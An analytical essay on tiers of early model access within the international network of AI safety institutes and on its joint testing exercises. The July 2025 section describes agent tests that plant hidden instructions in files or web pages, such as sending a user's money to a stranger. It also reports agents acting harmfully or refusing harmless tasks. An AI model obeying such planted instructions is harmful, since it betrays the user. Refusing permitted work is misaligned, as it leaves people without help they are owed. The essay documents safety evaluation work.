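Unequal access to new models doesn't by itself divide the Network. Astronomers can run a project together even if only two of them have time on the largest telescope, as long as those two share what they see and the others have useful work to do. Three questions help to test premise 4, the claim that unequal access split the Network into two tiers:

- Rights: do the Network's documents give some members more than others?
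- Stability: do the same members get early access from one model to the next?
- Exchange: do methods, results and warnings reach the members without early access?

By definition, a network has two tiers if some members consistently get early access and others don't. Members' rights and the exchange among them affect how much this division matters.

### What members promised each other

In Seoul in May 2024, the founding governments affirmed the importance of cooperation based on openness and transparency (UK Government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). A UK Government press release added that members would share information about models, including their limitations, capabilities and risks. This mattered most to members without early access, who had the most to learn. However, members can share such information without giving each other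 access to the models themselves.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes all ten members' bodies as technical organisations. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the American fact sheet for the launch, lists four areas of joint work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting tests, and inclusion and information sharing. A member can take part in all four without access to unreleased models.

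As the first chair, the United States had a special position, but the fact sheet left the Network's governance and structure for members to discuss. Britain became Network Coordinator after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The role evidently gives Britain no right to models, because nine months later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK institute early access.

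Members' contributions didn't match their access to developers either. South Korea pledged $7.2 million over four years for research on synthetic content, while the United States set aside $3.8 million for one year. On the same day, however, the US government announced a taskforce to test models for national security risks. Its members came from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other American bodies, so the most sensitive American testing was outside the Network from the start.

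The Network's July 2026 guide still lists the ten members alphabetically, without ranks. It doesn't include the formal tiers that Adan and colleagues proposed in 2024, so the Network doesn't have two tiers of members with different rights.

### Whether the same members get early access

The table shows some of the models for which access changed or caused a dispute. It leaves out several models that Britain tested before release without any known trouble, including o1 and GPT-5, so it makes British access look less reliable than it was.

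| Model | US centre | UK institute | Other eight members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, early 2024 | None known | None before release | None known |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | British results only | Before release | None known |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Before release | Before release | None known |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Unknown | After release | None known |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Comparable American organisations had access | None before release | None before release |
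| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Timing unknown | Before release | EU cybersecurity agency had it by 10 September |

Seven members have had no publicly known early access to any American frontier model since the Network began: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Some may have had unannounced access, but Anthropic said publicly that its agreement with Singapore gave no priority access.

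The group with early access has changed over time. Britain tested an unreleased Claude model before the Americans did and gave them the results, but it later didn't get early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Mythos 5.1. The EU may be joining the group, though its cybersecurity agency may have received Astra only after release, and that agency doesn't represent the EU in the Network.

Someone who believes in two tiers could reply that the UK institute can miss early access to a few models and still belong to the top tier. This is a fair answer for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google gave the institute early access to its next major model. It is less convincing for September 2026, when the US government asked two developers to make Britain wait, because Britain then needed US permission and so wasn't in the same position as the US.

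So the line is stable for the seven members below it but not for Britain, and premise 4 needs both.

### The joint testing exercises

The Network ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, in which several members tested the same models with an agreed method. Britain and Singapore helped lead all three, while the United States gradually dropped out. If early access had divided the Network's daily work, the United States and Britain would probably have dominated these exercises.

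| Exercise | Led by | Main models | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Six unnamed models | 9 |

#### November 2024: the same test, three scores

The pilot used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three leading institutes tested it on school maths problems and reading questions, some of which could not be answered from the text. The US centre also tested its general knowledge in 14 languages.

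The institutes knew that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. They wanted to find out whether three governments could get the same result from the same test. At first, Singapore scored the model at 89.9% on the maths problems, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and found that their software picked out the model's final answer in different ways and allowed it different amounts of text for reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

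On the reading test, the model scored 82.7 in the American team's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, on a scale that measures both completeness and precision. The American team had spent longer improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions. Nobody had made a mistake this time. A government that saw only the British result would have rated the model noticeably lower than a government that saw only the American result.

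In the language test, the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The American testers had given it worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap.

#### February 2025: checking the automatic grader

For the Paris AI summit, members tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, two more models that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how the members translated or checked questions in ten languages, including Malay, Farsi and Telugu. The questions covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests and used an AI model to grade the answers, and speakers of each language then reviewed the grades.

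The automatic grades looked fairly similar across languages, with some outliers in areas such as privacy. But the human reviewers disagreed with them in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An institute that trusted the automatic grades could have concluded, without good evidence, that the safeguards worked about equally well in every language.

Britain led separate cybersecurity tests on Mistral Large. The tests used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and about 13,000 prompts from a benchmark France had developed for its own use. Japan and South Korea provided translations. The members agreed on their prompts and software in advance this time, which made it quicker to compare results. The United States contributed input and analysis, though the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*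 (2025) doesn't list it as a participant.

#### July 2025: testing agents

Nine members tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, for a meeting in Vancouver. The United States did not take part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also credits Japan as a leader.

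Singapore gave two agents simulated tools and three kinds of task. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were harmless but easy to do unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

The larger model, whose developer doesn't release its weights, passed about 46% of the tasks on average across languages. The smaller, downloadable one passed about 23%. The pass rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail by doing something harmful, refusing a harmless task, or failing to use its tools properly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution.

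The agents did slightly better in English overall, but only the larger model showed this pattern. With 156 tasks per language and a single run, a difference of two percentage points was only about three tasks. Two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

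In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two downloadable models on Cybench and an easier set of 79 tasks called Intercode. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms that the AI Office helped run them. The three institutes varied the instructions, the tools, the amount of text an agent could produce and the randomness of its answers, but most of these changes made little difference. One model reached its text limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit hardly helped.

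On roughly half of the Intercode tasks, each model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others, so a single attempt can be misleading.

The published accounts contradict each other on one result. Seah and colleagues found that more randomness made Model E worse and left Model F largely unaffected, but UK AISI's shorter summary, *International joint testing exercise*, swaps the two models. Readers can catch a mistake like this only because the full results are public.

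#### Whether access limited the choice of models

There is no evidence that any of the exercises used an unreleased model. Anyone could download seven of the nine main models. The other two, an agent and a grader from July 2025, are unnamed, but Seah and colleagues cite the developers' statements about which languages these models supported. That suggests both were already on the market.

The Network didn't say that a lack of access determined its choices. The members described the first exercise as a "proof of concept", and in July 2025 they chose models that differed in size and openness and required the agents to be able to use tools. These were sensible criteria for comparing methods. Institutes trying to find out why their scores differ benefit from a model that each can run itself and that no developer can change halfway through.

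The members without early access might also not have been able to get an unreleased model if they had wanted one. But the exercises are poor evidence for two tiers, because they would probably have used released models anyway.

### What reaches members without early access

Institutes share methods easily. The July 2025 cybersecurity tests used a version of Cybench published by the US centre, which didn't take part. Testers also used British and Singaporean software. After the Network changed its name, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of agreed practices and open questions, so the United States was still involved in the Network's work on methods.

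In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises testers to decide what they want to measure, choose suitable existing tests and adjust their instructions until the results reflect what the model can do. It also advises them to check automatic graders against human judgement, a sensible precaution given the problems in Telugu and Farsi.

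The guide doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents or studies of whether people do better at a task with a model's help. The UK institute does all three with unreleased models, so the guide leaves out much of what members without early access would most like to learn. The Network may have left these out for reasons other than secrecy, since it said that new testers would probably start with automated tests, and it plans to work on agents next. The guide is public, so a private company in Brazil can use it as easily as the Kenyan member can.

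Results are harder to share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal that testers publish as much as possible but withhold dangerous details, such as ways to break safeguards or questions about biological weapons. Withholding these details from the public makes sense, but another government may need them to protect itself.

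Members could exchange the details privately, but *AI Safety Institutes* points out that countries would need secure channels and that their legal roles differ. For example, the UK institute needs developers' goodwill, and if it tells the EU's AI Office about a flaw, it may be giving evidence to a body that can fine the developer.

Warnings seem to reach institutes least reliably of all, at least when they concern what the US government is about to do. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) reports an interview with Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, after a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. Kim said the American restrictions on Mythos had unsettled national institutes. Delegates wanted the US government to share relevant information earlier, before it took similar action again.

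Kim is only one official, but as head of the host country's institute he was in a good position to know. It isn't clear which delegates asked for the information or whether any were British. UK AISI's account of the Network's meeting in Seoul that month covers the new guide, British testing tools and open scientific questions, but doesn't mention Mythos. Both accounts could be accurate, since public summaries of such meetings rarely dwell on complaints about a member.

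The delegates asked for information rather than models, which suggests that they were worried about a different dividing line from the one in premise 4. As worded, the June directive had covered Britain as well as South Korea. Kim also worried that tighter American and Chinese controls could leave countries outside the leading group at a strategic disadvantage.

The Network announced that its next collective step would be more guidance on testing, particularly of agents. When Britain's access came into question in September, its minister lobbied Washington directly. That was natural for a close ally, but any access he secured was for Britain, not the Network.

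### Two other ways to describe the Network

Under Premise 4, the United States and Britain share the top tier. One alternative is that the United States is alone in that tier and Britain depends on it. Another is that members lie along a gradient rather than in tiers, and can move up or down it.

| Description | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two tiers | Seven members have no known early access | British access has come and gone; members work together across the line |
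| United States alone at the top | The June directive, Mythos 5.1 and the September request | Britain tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet first; it had Astra before release |
| Gradient | Britain has moved, and perhaps the EU | No known movement by the other seven |

Putting the United States alone at the top fits the events of 2026 well. The US government could restrict access for every other member, and none of them could readily do the same to it. It also fits the Network's joint work, since nine members took part in the July 2025 exercise and only the United States did not. But it doesn't fit 2024, when the US centre learned about an unreleased American model from British testers. It also puts Britain in the same group as Kenya, although Britain has tested many unreleased models and Kenya has no known access to any.

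A gradient is consistent with all of this, but almost no evidence would count against it if members can have any level of access and change level at any time. The description would be more useful if it were used to predict that Japan, Singapore or South Korea will test an American frontier model before release within the next few years. If none of them does, the gradient has a large gap between the institutes that get pre-release access to these models and those that don't.

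The ranking also depends on the measure. The EU ranks first among the foreign members in legal power to demand a model. Singapore has a strong claim to be near the top in joint testing, but in early access it is with the seven at the bottom.

For early access alone, the best description is that the US government can block access for every other member, Britain usually gets it, and at least seven members don't. The EU's position is uncertain until someone publishes the date it received Astra.

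### The case for leaving early tests to a few institutes

Even if the Network doesn't have two tiers, only a few of its members test unreleased models. This might be a sensible arrangement.

The strongest argument for unequal access is security, since each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. Developers might also reasonably worry about some differences between institutes. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* reports that many people at Japan's institute, including some of its leaders, work there part-time while keeping jobs in industry. This helps the institute keep up with the technology, but a developer may not want to share an unreleased model with someone who also works for another company.

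One possible reply is that sending testers abroad can be safer than sharing models. A Japanese tester could work at the UK institute for a few weeks, on British computers and under British security rules, without the Japanese institute receiving a login. Britain and Canada already have an agreement on staff exchanges. The developer would still have to consent, and the US government might have to as well, but no additional site would hold the model.

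A small group also avoids duplication. According to NIST, reducing duplication was one of the Network's original aims, and *AI Safety Institutes* suggested that countries might specialise by region or subject.

Some duplicate testing is useful. In November 2024, Singapore's maths score was more than six points too low, and the three institutes discovered this only because they had all run the same test. If Singapore had been the sole tester, everyone might have believed its result. Supporters of a small group can answer that three institutes were enough to find the error, and that they found it using a public model. That is a good argument against having ten early testers, but it also supports having more than one.

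A small group can act faster too. Fort compared three possible groups for setting international standards, which is a different task from testing but involves a similar choice. She rated a group of like-minded countries high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, which is the extent to which affected countries have a say and trust the result. She gave a globally inclusive group the opposite ratings. The like-minded group had 11 members, so a group of two institutes might be even faster and less legitimate.

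The remaining argument is that if a few institutes publish their work, everyone can benefit from it. Governments that couldn't test Mythos Preview could still read the UK institute's findings on it, and a reliable summary is enough for many decisions.

This argument depends on the few institutes with early access publishing their findings. If they don't, the others are disadvantaged by the arrangement and get little in return. The US centre has stopped releasing its research, and a summary may leave out details that another government's specialists need.

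### The case against

Critics can point first to languages and local systems. Users in Nairobi or Seoul may ask a model questions that a tester in London would not think of, and may connect it to different software. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the July 2025 exercise, including some on phishing and impersonation.

The exercises offer only partial support. They didn't establish that models are generally less safe outside English, and in July 2025 there was no consistent pattern across languages. There is stronger evidence that automatic graders make more mistakes in some languages, and that people who speak those languages can notice the mistakes. An institute in London therefore can't just borrow a set of Telugu questions, because it also needs someone who reads Telugu to check the answers.

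Supporters of concentration can reply that this doesn't require early access for everyone. South Korea could send its questions to the UK institute, which could run them on an unreleased model and send the answers back for Korean reviewers to read. This seems a good compromise if the developer allows the institute to share the answers. Otherwise, South Korea can test the model only after release, when some users may already have run into the problems.

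A harder objection is that nobody can independently repeat the early tests. At the launch in 2024, members agreed that assessments of a model's risks should be reproducible. Yet when British and American testers examined the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn, they mostly ran different tests, so even two institutes with early access didn't check each other's work. In the pilot, teams with broadly the same plan got reading scores that differed by more than nine points, which is a reason to treat a single institute's score with some caution.

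Others can repeat at least some of the work on most models after release, but not on models that a developer never releases to the public, such as Mythos Preview, or on versions with the safeguards removed. Governments will rely most heavily on one institute's findings about these models, which are also the ones that worry them most.

The last objection is that a developer or its home government can withdraw access. If the world relies on the US and UK institutes and Britain loses access, only the small US centre is left. Other countries take a risk if they plan around a service that they don't control and that neither institute has promised to provide.

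But admitting more foreign testers wouldn't remove this risk. If the Japanese, Canadian and French institutes had all been regular testers when Mythos 5.1 came out, they would presumably have been shut out along with the British one. A larger group protects against a mistake or a crisis at one institute, but not against a decision in Washington that applies to all foreigners.

Early notice and shared results would help more, because a government can prepare for a model it can't test if it learns in time what the model can do. The delegates' request in Seoul was therefore reasonable. The United States could tell other members what it had found and what it was about to restrict without giving any of them a model.
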